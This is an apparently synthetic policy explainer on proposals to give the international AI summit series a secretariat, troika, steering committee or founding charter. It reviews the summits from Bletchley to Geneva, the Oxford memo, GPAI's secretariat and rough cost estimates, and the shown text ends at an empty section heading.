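# Proposals to give the AI summit series a secretariat, steering committee or troika

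## How the AI summits are run without a permanent body

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, joined by companies, researchers and civil society groups, discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence and how to govern it. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. No treaty set up the series, and no organisation runs it. Each host government decides what to call its summit, what to discuss and whom to invite.

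Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups have proposed giving the series a small permanent office, a coordinating group of successive hosts, a committee to set direction, or a founding text that defines its membership. To judge these proposals, readers need some idea of what hosts do now and which tasks no one does.

### The summits so far

| Summit | Dates | Host | One main result |
|---|---|---|---|
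| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-host | Safety commitments by AI companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Joint statement, without the United States |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration, with 91 endorsers |
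| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come |
| Sixth summit | 2028 | United Arab Emirates (announced) | Still to come |

Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) list them in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (the Oxford memo). With Britain, that makes the 28 countries and the EU that the UK government (2023) counted behind the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration set out a shared view of the risks and opportunities of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

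The same participants met again six months later at the Seoul summit, which kept Bletchley's format of a ministerial day for everyone and a separate session for a smaller group of leaders, this time held online. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, which the Australian Department of Industry republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But Velasco and colleagues regard the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the key outcome. In these, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to assess their models' risks, to set a threshold above which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that threshold.

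France changed both the summit's name and its scale. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, interprets the move from "safety" to "action" as a turn towards the adoption of AI. The Carnegie Endowment counted over a hundred participating countries. India went further in the same direction and opened its summit to some 300,000 people. Among attendees' accounts, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", while *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the research institute IAPS, notes that company executives in Delhi talked of human-level AI within years and that the official declaration left out frontier AI. The United States, which had not joined the Paris statement, endorsed the Delhi declaration.

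### What a host does

Governments offer to host the summits, and Velasco and colleagues describe the selection of hosts as ad hoc. The Swiss case supports that description. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council declared its wish to host and told two ministries to start preparing, in contact with India (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In January 2026 the council confirmed its intention and said that a final decision would follow at the Delhi summit, but did not say who would make it (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Three weeks later President Guy Parmelin told the leaders in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit (Swiss government, *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi*, 2026).

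It is less clear who will host the summit after that. Swissinfo (2026) reported that Parmelin also named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. But in May 2026 Swiss officials told an online workshop that the Emirates and Japan had both "expressed interest" in hosting future summits, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The series has no procedure for choosing hosts, so it is hard to say when an offer becomes a decision.

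The host then assembles a temporary team. In August 2023, less than three months before the Bletchley summit, the UK government presented the prime minister's two representatives in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. They were Matt Clifford, who ran a firm that invests in start-ups, and Jonathan Black, who had prepared G7 and G20 summits for Britain. France built a larger team. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Anne Bouverot as Special Envoy, and five thematic envoys worked under her with international contact groups, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. India set up seven working groups, each with an Indian chair and a foreign co-chair.

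Switzerland is organising the 2027 Geneva summit within its federal administration. The ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC) leads, working with the foreign and economics ministries. A Delegate above the ministries coordinates their work. In August 2026 the Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti to that post (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). She headed CERN, the particle physics laboratory at Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to help shape the summit's direction, bring in high-level figures from Switzerland and abroad, and prompt initiatives that the summit might produce. The foreign ministry also has its own project lead, Ambassador Markus Reubi. He was already at work in April, when the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace held a first workshop for 40 people at the government's invitation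 (ICT4Peace, 2026).

The host also chooses the summit's name and themes, and these have varied. Britain published five objectives for Bletchley two months ahead, most of them about frontier risks. In an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, Bouverot explained France's new title by saying that "safety" tends to focus attention on risks. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including energy efficiency, skills and access to AI resources. Geneva's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

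A host country can pursue both national and international aims at a summit, and it decides how to rank them. Albert Rösti, the minister who heads DETEC, told a forum in Bern in September 2026 that the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He placed the state's own contribution under "trust" and spoke there of international cooperation, since no country can settle the open questions of AI regulation alone.

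The host is also responsible for funding and logistics. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost around CHF 6 million, not including the preparatory events. The money will come from existing federal funds, supplemented by third-party contributions. Because some of these contributions may come from sponsors, the council has specified that they will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The summit will be held at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" will let governments, businesses, researchers and civil society start the discussion in the months before the summit.

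Much of this was decided late. The date, format and scope were still open in May 2026, three months after Parmelin's announcement. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Rösti gave the date in July, at a United Nations meeting on AI governance. The theme and the Delegate followed in August. That leaves Gianotti a little over ten months to prepare, more than Clifford and Black had, but for a far larger kind of event.

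The host also chooses the guests, and being invited to one summit does not entitle a guest to be invited to the next. A host can keep the list short, as Britain did, or invite most of the world. It can also hold one session for everyone and another for a few leaders.

A summit's host needs a text ready for the guests to endorse. Governments usually leave this work to sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of state or government who negotiate a summit's outcome in advance. On 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders gathered in New Delhi, officials in Brussels sent EU delegations a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries' names. Apart from those placeholders, the final version in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) differs from the draft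 only in a handful of corrections to spelling and grammar. Leaders at the summit could only add their country's name or withhold it.

Last, the host hands over to the next one, and the two governments decide how much to pass on and in what form. In its closing statement as chair of the Bletchley summit, Britain passed work on to the summits in Korea and France. Successive hosts have usually cooperated in some form, even if only by sharing the chair.

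### What the series does not have

The summit series has no staff or common budget. Gianotti is the Swiss government's Delegate for one summit, as Bouverot was France's envoy for another, and each team's files and contacts belong to its own government. A host country must pay for its summit with domestic funds or sponsorship. This probably reduces the number of candidates, although India's turn as host shows that hosting is not limited to rich countries.

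The series also lacks a charter, so it has no agreed purpose against which to judge a host's choice of themes. It has no members either. A government takes part when a host invites it and is bound, politically at most, by each text it chooses to endorse. The United States could therefore stay out of the Paris statement and join the New Delhi Declaration a year later without leaving or rejoining an organization. A voting rule would make little difference, because a government that dislikes a text can decline to endorse it. Drafters respond by making texts easier to endorse. The New Delhi Declaration, for example, uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages.

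Perhaps the most practical gap is that no rule requires a government or company to report at one summit on what it promised at an earlier one. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were to present their frameworks for managing risk in Paris. After the New Delhi summit, two summits after Seoul, IAPS noted that several of them had still not published one. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention Seoul or any other earlier summit. A host may take up the work of earlier summits, as the leaders at Seoul did when they expressly built on Bletchley, but a host with other priorities can ignore it.

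The summits' loose format was deliberate. Velasco and colleagues, who want more structure, acknowledge that it initially helped win governments over because each host could shape its summit as it wished.

### Secretariat, troika, steering committee, charter

Four terms recur in the proposals. They concern different questions, though people sometimes use them as if they were larger and smaller versions of one thing.

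A secretariat is an office that does a forum's administrative work. It keeps records, arranges meetings, helps with drafting and follows up on what participants agreed, but it need not have any say over the agenda.

A troika is a coordinating group of the previous, current and next hosts. For the Geneva summit, it would consist of India, Switzerland and, if it hosts in 2028 as announced, the United Arab Emirates. With each summit, the earliest host leaves and a new one joins. The troika's basic function is the handover between hosts, though proposals often give it further tasks. The Oxford memo, for example, discusses a troika as a light substitute for a secretariat, as a body that could draw up the guest list and as a contributor to the agenda.

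In the proposals, a steering committee is a standing group that sets direction across several summits. Its members may be states, or states together with companies, experts and civil society. The French summit also had a body called a steering committee, but it served only that summit and so was not one in this sense. Its members came from governments, international organisations, business, civil society and academia, and Bouverot kept them informed.

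A founding charter is an agreed text, binding or not, that states a forum's purpose, members, terms of membership and procedures. The New Delhi Declaration takes note of a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", but that charter concerns access to computing power and other AI resources, not how the summits work.

Existing forums combine these elements in different ways. The G7 has settled members and a fixed order of hosts, but its small administrative team changes with each presidency. The G20 relies on a troika to pass knowledge from one host to the next. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that France and Canada launched in 2018, began as a formal organisation and has its secretariat at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Velasco and colleagues observe that the AI summits would instead have to build an institution out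 of meetings that already take place. For example, governments could accept an office to keep the records and still refuse to define the membership.

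## The general case for a standing structure, 2024 to 2026

At Bletchley, Britain had arranged for South Korea and France to host the next summits. In the months before the Paris summit of February 2025, nobody had announced another to follow it. Two papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, discussed what should come next.

In *The AI Summit Series*, Lucia Velasco asked what the series was for. Bletchley had dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris was to have five workstreams, including the future of work. Velasco saw some benefit in this breadth because the topics overlap, but she thought it also caused problems. Senior politicians and executives already choose each year between the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several AI meetings, and they will skip a summit that offers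 nothing distinct. Those who do come cannot engage deeply with five workstreams at once. Hosts, especially those with fewer resources, also find it harder to build on each other's work, and declarations on different topics become difficult to track as they accumulate.

She proposed narrowing the series' focus to advanced AI. The summits would bring together governments, companies and civil society, and work closely with the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models. To keep the subject steady, organisers would agree on themes and goals for the next three to five years, and joint working groups would continue from one summit to the next.

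Velasco did not ask for a secretariat there, but her argument about what the summits should discuss raises the question of who has the authority to decide. If the organisers of one summit write the framework, the organisers of the next can rewrite it or ignore it.

The other GovAI paper, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (January 2025), is more about procedure. In it, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues set three tests for Paris: a secure future for the series, senior participants from the United States and China, and progress on earlier promises. To secure the series' future, they wanted a regular schedule, a focused scope and a more transparent way of choosing hosts. They thought the pace of AI might justify a summit every six to nine months. But heads of government are hard to assemble that often, so hosts probably need to know their turn two summits ahead. Dennis and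 colleagues also saw a case for choosing hosts that are home to leading AI companies. Because this would exclude most countries, they suggested pairing each such host with a partner from elsewhere.

The summits have since become less frequent. Less than seven months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, then nearly nine before Paris and a year before New Delhi. Sixteen months will separate New Delhi from Geneva. A government or company that promises to report at the next summit now has more than twice as long to do so as it had after Bletchley, and the promise could be forgotten in that time.

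Dennis and colleagues also wanted to preserve this series in particular because, apart from the UN, it was the only international AI forum of which China considered itself a founding member. China does not accept the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to discuss global governance, and they thought the UN was poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. They therefore advised against asking for too much too soon, and suggested that holding participants to existing commitments might matter more than adding stronger ones.

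### The Oxford memo

Velasco also led the writing of the Oxford memo, which makes the case at greatest length. It came out on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The same text reappeared unrevised as a preprint in January 2026, still describing the summit as upcoming.

The memo by Velasco and colleagues had thirty authors, some with first-hand knowledge of the summits. Henry de Zoete had advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024, led the country's work on the Bletchley summit and co-led its negotiations for Seoul. Representatives of past organisers also took part in an expert workshop that informed the memo. Three authors were scholars at Chinese institutions: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Lu Chuanying, who studies cyberspace governance. Two more came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. Don Wallace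 and Joslyn Barnhart worked at Google DeepMind.

This is an unusually wide group, but the list of names is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because, according to a notice at the front, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. The Chinese scholars do not necessarily want a secretariat, and their authorship is not evidence of what the Chinese government wants. Some authors also had a stake in the matter. De Zoete had helped to run the two summits that the memo treats as successes, and its proposed core group would include leading AI companies, of which Google DeepMind is one.

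The memo describes itself as a practical guide for decision-makers, not academic research. It divides the problem into five design questions and chooses among three or four options for each.

| Design question | Options considered | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation; bidding; regional groups; joint hosting | Bidding within a region, with regions taking turns; decision two years ahead |
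| What kind of secretariat? | Light coordination by the host; hybrid; formal and independent | Hybrid: a small core team stays on, and each host adds its own staff |
| Who takes part? | Host's choice; fixed criteria; core group plus guests; all countries | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for wider participation |
| Who sets the agenda? | Host; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; steering committee | Three successive hosts together, with a multi-year roadmap and a committee of core members |
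| How often? | Yearly with continuing work; about every six months; yearly with interim meetings | Yearly, with interim technical and ministerial meetings |

The core group, Track 1, would work on the governance of advanced AI. Track 2 would bring in many more countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The sixth recommendation is regular engagement with the UN and the international network of AI safety institutes. The paper also argues that advanced AI should remain the main subject of the series because no other forum is devoted to it. It acknowledges that critics may find the line between advanced AI and the rest of AI governance artificial, but argues that the particular risks justify a separate track.

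Most of the proposals in the table depend on the third row, because Track 1 countries would bid to host, choose among the bids, sit on the steering committee and attend the interim meetings. Nobody can do any of this until governments agree on which countries belong to Track 1. The secretariat is the main exception, since a few officials could keep records even if the series had no members.

### Continuity and the host's ownership

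A standing structure would preserve knowledge from one summit to the next. Officials could track promises between summits, and new hosts, particularly those with few resources, would not have to start from nothing. But hosts would lose some control, which is much of what attracts them to hosting. Velasco and colleagues explain how host control benefited everyone at the early summits. A president or prime minister who can shape a summit around national interests puts personal prestige into it. This makes the event more visible, which helps sherpas extract commitments from other participants. If every summit has to follow the same rules, the host's leader may care less about it, leaving the sherpas with less to bargain with.

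The paper concludes that sustained political will matters more than any specific design. This seems right, but it creates a timing problem. Governments can most easily create a secretariat or committee while their leaders are enthusiastic, which is also when the series seems to work well without one. Once the enthusiasm fades and a structure would be useful, there may be nobody willing to give up control for it or pay for it.

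The two tracks are meant as a compromise. Core countries would decide what to discuss about advanced AI, while the host would choose the themes of the wider programme and keep the final say over what its summit delivers. India's summit gives some idea of how this would constrain a host. The seven pillars, the huge attendance and the emphasis on skills and access would all have fitted into Track 2. But India would also have had to run a Track 1 meeting whose agenda it did not set alone. The summit could hardly have ended with a political declaration that left out frontier AI, because under the proposal governments should concentrate their declarations on Track 1.

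How much freedom a host loses also depends on the kind of structure, and the amount of structure is a poor guide to that loss. The paper ranks its options for a secretariat from low to high institutionalisation and associates the higher levels with less flexibility. Yet a rule about whom to invite, which needs no staff, restricts a host much more than a permanently staffed office that only keeps a list of past promises. The office just makes those promises harder to overlook. A host that wants to protect its freedom might therefore reasonably accept the office and refuse the rule, even though the office costs more.

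### The reverse path

Governments usually create an organisation first, by treaty or agreement, and its secretariat then calls the meetings. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, for instance, organises the annual COP conferences. The AI summits began before any such organisation existed, so Velasco and colleagues call this a "reverse" path to institutionalisation.

Holding summits first and adding a permanent structure later has some advantages. It costs little at the beginning, and governments can build some trust and find out whether the summits are worth having, and which tasks need permanent staff, before they commit themselves. The paper warns, though, that negotiations may become more complicated later, when there are more issues and participants to accommodate.

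This has probably happened already. The 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley all agreed to the same declaration, and they could have added a page on how to continue the series. By New Delhi there were 91 endorsers. A founding text would now have to settle whether all of them are members and whether the original participants have a special position, which China may expect as a self-described founder. According to the paper, informal support plausibly works less well as a forum grows. If so, each summit increases the need for an institution while making it harder for participants to agree on one.

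A summit series can also formalise only part of its structure. The G7 and the G20 have settled members but have met for many years without a permanent secretariat of their own. For the AI summits, settling the membership looks like the hardest part to formalise, and creating a secretariat looks like the easiest.

### The update of July 2026

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues returned to their recommendations in a briefing subtitled "One Year Later". The series had grown, and governments had announced hosts through 2028, but Velasco and colleagues found that it still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. They thought this limited its long-term effect on policy.

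In their summary, they renew the case for the two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agenda-setting, and technical meetings to complement the summits. They leave out bidding and regional rotation. They may still support both but find the choice of hosts less urgent now that governments have begun to name hosts further ahead, even without a vote or a rule. They also leave out regular engagement with the UN, although they count the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance among the main changes since their first memo.

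Their reason for wanting more structure has changed too. In early 2025 they hoped to prolong the success of two summits, but in 2026 they want to ensure that growing public engagement does not displace work on frontier AI. This more defensive argument may not appeal to a host that regards public engagement as the purpose of its summit.

Fourteen people wrote the update. Ten of them had worked on the original memo, including Velasco, Barnhart and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and four were new: Reed Schuler, Jonathan Barry, Stephen Casper and Daniel Zhang. De Zoete, the five people from Chinese organisations and the three from GovAI are not listed on the update. There is no sign of a quarrel, but the update lacks the range of names that gave the memo some of its authority.

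The number of publications also overstates how many people have reached the same view independently. Four of the five people who wrote GovAI's January paper later signed the Oxford memo. (The fifth, Ben Clifford, is not the Matt Clifford who prepared the Bletchley summit.) *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has an entry on formalising the series. But it is hardly independent of the Oxford work, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* page lists the report among the initiative's own publications.

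Others have noticed the same problem but have not settled on the same solution. After the New Delhi summit, Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* described concern that new charters, coalitions and platforms would duplicate each other while participants failed to follow through on earlier summits. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) called for processes that could sustain cooperation beyond one summit cycle, but it looked to the UN's Global Dialogue, rather than to the summits, for the accountability mechanisms that the New Delhi Declaration lacks.

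### Did the format produce the early successes?

The case for preserving the series rests partly on a claim about what caused its early achievements, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' commitments at Seoul. Velasco and colleagues credit its unique format, its regular schedule and its ability to secure concrete commitments. Citing that ability mostly restates the achievements. The schedule is a more plausible cause. At Seoul, governments could ask companies to present their safety frameworks in Paris because everyone knew there would be a summit there. But such a deadline only requires someone to name the next host in good time, which Britain had done without a secretariat or a charter.

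That leaves the format as an explanation, but the paper itself mentions a rival one, that the early summits attracted so much high-level support because of determined efforts by the leaders of host countries such as Britain and France.

If "format" means each host's freedom to run its summit as it likes, the later summits are evidence against the claim, because France and India had the same freedom and got different results. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a meeting that abandoned the caution of its predecessors and revealed deep fractures in international AI governance. In New Delhi, companies again made voluntary promises, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* reported as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IAPS judged these much less focused on severe risks than the commitments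 made at Seoul.

"Format" could also mean, more narrowly, a fairly small group of governments meeting with company executives present and advanced AI as the main subject. Bletchley and Seoul fit this description, but Paris and New Delhi do not. This version of the claim fits the evidence better, but so does the rival explanation, because the format and the people in charge changed at the same time. Seoul kept Bletchley's format under a new host, but it is a weak test because Britain co-hosted and de Zoete was one of the lead negotiators, so much of the leadership carried over as well.

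Committed leaders cannot be the whole explanation either. President Macron took the Paris summit seriously. Dennis and colleagues note that he and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI nine months beforehand, and that Macron's envoy went to Beijing to prepare for China's participation. Paris still did not turn out like Bletchley, perhaps because a leader can care a great deal about a summit and want something else from it. The first hosts also had expertise in advanced AI safety, which Velasco and colleagues warn later hosts may lack. The US government had changed too, and Dennis and colleagues observed before Paris that the incoming administration was shifting the conversation from safety towards national security. With only four summits to compare, and so much changing between the second and the third, it is not possible to say how much each factor contributed.

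The case for a standing structure also depends on what counts as success. The Oxford memo defines it as agreement on advanced AI. A government that was not invited to Bletchley might think the series achieved most in New Delhi, where many more countries took part. For that government, a structure that brought back the old subject and put a core group in charge of it would be a step backwards.

Because the causes of the early results are uncertain, expectations of a standing structure should be modest. If the loose format was responsible, more rules might endanger what worked. If committed leaders were responsible, a secretariat cannot replace them, though it could follow up on the promises they leave behind. Some evidence supports this smaller role. In November 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, the UK's AI Safety Institute and GovAI held a conference at which companies gave detailed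 updates on the safety frameworks they had promised, as Dennis and colleagues report. Both organisations had their own staff and a continuing interest in the subject, and they could do this although neither belonged to the series and France was by then preparing the next summit. More recently, *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, included a promise to track summit commitments. Follow-up seems to need a lasting organisation of some kind, but it may not have to belong to the series. Outside organisations, however, have no authority to insist on an answer from companies that have not kept their promises.

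## A small permanent secretariat

A secretariat could write to a company on behalf of the governments that had received that company's promise, which an outside institute cannot do. It would also still exist after the host's team disbanded. Like an outside institute, though, it could not force companies or governments to answer.

### Host-run, hybrid or independent

Velasco and colleagues compare three ways to staff the series. Under light coordination, which is close to present practice, the host's civil servants do nearly all the work, perhaps with a small working group. The host pays, and the staff have no authority apart from the host's. This costs little and lets a government change course quickly, but the quality of the records varies between summits, and much of the knowledge is lost when the team leaves.

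A hybrid secretariat keeps a core team across several summits, and each host adds its own staff. The core team needs continuing funds, which the memo mentions only briefly. The team has no power over the host, which still shapes the agenda and invites the guests. Governments get a modest institutional memory and can enlarge the office later if the series grows. The main drawbacks are the running cost and a somewhat slower response when a host wants to do things differently.

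An independent secretariat has its own budget, staff and decision-making, so no single government or company controls it. An international organisation might house it, as the OECD does for GPAI, or governments might create it by a separate agreement. It would offer the most continuity, employ specialists and have the authority to track promises between summits. But governments would first have to negotiate its mandate and funding, and summit hosts would lose flexibility. An organisation that housed the secretariat might also gain influence over it, and non-member countries might not trust the secretariat.

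Velasco and colleagues recommend the hybrid because it would preserve knowledge without the rigidity and possible bureaucracy of an independent body. Under their timetable, governments would begin to set up the office within six months and settle the rules on participation over the next six.

The hybrid is attractive partly because the memo leaves the hardest details open. It does not specify the core team's size, budget, location or employer. If a host's ministry employs the team, its members are the host's civil servants and may have to leave when the summit ends. If an international organisation employs them, the hybrid looks much like a small independent secretariat with a narrow mandate.

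### One summit cycle

The memo does not set a calendar for the office's tasks, but GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) list the duties of a comparable office in detail. Together, the two texts suggest how a year might go if a summit took place every February.

In the first weeks after a summit, the core team would collect the declaration, the list of endorsers, the side agreements and the company pledges, and record who had promised what and by when. GPAI's secretariat similarly keeps the minutes and official correspondence of its governing council. The outgoing host would keep its internal papers and decide which of them to share. The next host would benefit greatly from knowing which governments had resisted which sentences, but the outgoing host might well prefer not to share that.

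In spring the core team would brief the new host on the promises that fell due that year, pass on contacts and explain what went wrong last time. The host would appoint its own team, probably much larger than the core, and choose the summit's name, themes and guests. Under GPAI's 2022 rules, the incoming chair proposed the next year's themes and the other members had to approve them. A summit host would need such approval only if there were also a steering committee, which the memo proposes separately from the hybrid secretariat.

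By early summer the host might have an outline of its declaration. The host would write the text and decide what to change, while the core team would circulate it, collect comments and point out where it contradicted or ignored an earlier summit's text. The team could also remind the host of a timetable for circulating drafts. The rules that GPAI (2024) drew up for its merger with the OECD's AI work give delegates three weeks to read documents before a meeting. EU delegations had nine days to review the revised New Delhi draft.

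An interim meeting would follow around August. Velasco and colleagues describe a version in which a core group of countries reviews technical progress, discusses an interim report on the state of the science and prepares input for the summit. The office would prepare the papers and write the minutes, while the host would decide whether to hold the meeting in its own country, online or elsewhere. This is probably the most demanding step for a few administrators, because they could not judge the science themselves and would have to rely on the AI safety institutes or other outside experts.

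Shortly before the summit, the core team would report on what participants had done since the last one. The host would decide whether to put the report on the agenda. If the office needed the host's permission to publish, a host could withhold an awkward report. The right to publish a factual report without that permission may matter more to the office's usefulness than its size or budget.

### GPAI's unstable office

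GPAI, which started work in 2020 with fifteen founding members, shows how hard it can be to keep even a small secretariat going. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), GPAI's founders attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat's funding was unpredictable, and its staff changed often. Turnover is particularly damaging in an office that exists to preserve knowledge, because governments paying for it lose most of what the staff learned if people leave every year or two.

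The 2022 terms of reference made the funding more secure. They provided for members to pay equal shares, commit each year's money before the year began and agree a budget for three years at a time. However, contributions remained voluntary, and the secretariat's duties were subject to available funding.

The agreement under which the OECD housed GPAI's secretariat ran out at the end of 2023, and GPAI members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 while a working group considered either a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's own AI work. Members chose the merger. GPAI's executive council approved the final terms on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object.

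GPAI had a founding text, elected chairs and 29 members when this happened. The AI summits have no members, so it is unclear who would sign an agreement to house their office. Two or three governments could sign one on their own, as Canada and France did with the OECD for GPAI. But Brookings reports that other GPAI members felt little ownership, because the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the substantive work and the two founders seemed to control it.

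Opponents of a secretariat often worry that it would grow into a bureaucracy. At a workshop that the Global Network Initiative helped run in May 2026, participants asked for promises with named owners and a plan for the time between summits, but did not want "a new bureaucracy". The memo counts the hybrid's ability to expand its resources and mandate as an advantage, which gives opponents some reason for concern.

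Small offices do not always grow, though. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a support unit with three staff in 2006 and agreed to a fourth post only in 2022. The unit provides administrative support for the treaty's meetings and circulates members' annual reports, but it does not judge whether members comply. Members must agree on its tasks and budget, which has probably helped keep it small. A summit secretariat could have similar limits, such as a fixed number of posts and a mandate that lapses unless governments renew it.

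GPAI's office also did not become a large bureaucracy, and the OECD, which housed it, absorbed it. Brookings welcomed the merger, which replaced uncertain contributions with a share of the OECD's regular budget and removed an overlapping secretariat. A government that wants the AI summits to remain a separate forum should probably worry at least as much about a secretariat being absorbed as about it growing.

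Brookings also makes a more basic argument against new offices. It says the many overlapping bodies that deal with AI, from the G7 to the AI safety institutes and the summits themselves, form a network that already works as a "secretariat" because it provides continuity while presidencies rotate, and it advises governments to use those bodies. The summits since then do not support this view very well. The network was in place when several companies failed to publish the frameworks they had promised at Seoul, and when India's declaration left out every earlier summit. A secretariat might not have prevented either, but it would at least have had the job of reminding the companies and the host.

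### The OECD's support for the G20

The memo gives only one example of a hybrid, the OECD's work for the G20, and describes it as controversial. When a G20 presidency invites it, the OECD provides analysis and data and monitors members' progress on their commitments. Its secretary-general attends the leaders' summit. The presidency keeps control because it decides what to ask for, and the G20 does not have to recruit or house staff.

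This arrangement does not fit the memo's definition very well. The OECD's staff work for a separate organisation with its own members and views on economic policy, and are not a core team that the G20 retains between summits. Eight of the G20's nineteen member countries, including China and India, do not belong to the OECD. They have little say over the organisation that monitors their promises, which could lead to disputes even if its analysis is fair.

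The G20 has considered a secretariat of its own. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggested that a permanent one could help make the group more representative, though this would take time. Cameron (2011) proposed a more modest version in *Governance for growth*, a report he wrote as British prime minister. According to *PM launches global governance report*, published by his office, he wanted to formalise the G20's troika and support it with a small secretariat. Officials from G20 countries would staff the secretariat, and the current presidency would house and chair it.

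G20 leaders welcomed the report at their Cannes summit that November. According to the communiqué, which the news site euinside quoted, they agreed to formalise the troika and keep the G20 an informal group. They could also have created the secretariat, which, unlike the troika, required staff, but they did not. This is only one precedent for the AI summits.

### A rough estimate of the cost

Before the merger, each GPAI member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000 a year. If all 29 members had paid in full, the office would have received about €1.6 million, but the rules allowed exceptions, so it may have received less. Canada, France and Japan funded the expert centres separately, and the chair paid for the ministerial meetings.

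Brookings gives a much higher figure, advising anyone who starts a new international body to plan on at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That figure is for bodies that might convene experts and produce their own work, as GPAI did. An office that mainly kept records, circulated drafts and arranged one interim meeting would need less.

The estimate below assumes four to six staff, slightly more than the Biological Weapons Convention's unit has, because the AI summits would also need someone to deal with companies and prepare the interim meeting. The cost per person, which includes pensions and office space, is also an assumption.

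| Rough yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 people at €150,000 = €600,000 | 6 people at €200,000 = €1.2 million |
| Interim meeting, travel, translation, records | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Total | €800,000 | €1.6 million |

The upper total is close to what GPAI's members would have paid together, so the range is at least plausible. The range is very roughly an eighth to a quarter of the CHF 6 million Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. But the office would cost money even in years without a summit, while Switzerland's 2027 budget does not have to cover anything after its summit.

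These sums are small for most governments. Velasco and colleagues name sixteen possible participants for the Track 1 core group. If they split the cost equally, each would pay between €50,000 and €100,000 a year. If all 91 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration split it, each would pay less than €20,000. But the summit series has no formal members who could be required to pay, so the first contributions would have to be voluntary.

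A low fee like GPAI's present one would not solve this. Members that do not contribute to the OECD's core budget pay €20,000 a year. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists eight countries outside the OECD, so their fees come to about €160,000, enough for perhaps one official. The fee can be this low because the OECD's budget pays for most of the secretariat. An office without a parent organisation would have to raise the full amount.

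AI companies could easily pay for the whole office, but it would also report on some of them. Brookings warns that money from large technology companies or rich countries comes with conditions. Even scrupulous staff might find it awkward to report that their largest sponsor had missed a deadline.

How governments pay also depends on who employs the staff. Brookings found that governments can hardly fund another government's centre but can more easily fund an international organisation. If Switzerland kept the core team in one of its ministries, other countries would probably have to help by lending officials. The budget would then be much smaller, since each official could stay on their home government's payroll. Officials on loan usually go home after a few years, but overlapping terms would deal with the turnover. They may also find it difficult to report frankly on their own governments,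 and overlapping terms would not solve that problem.

### Where the office would sit

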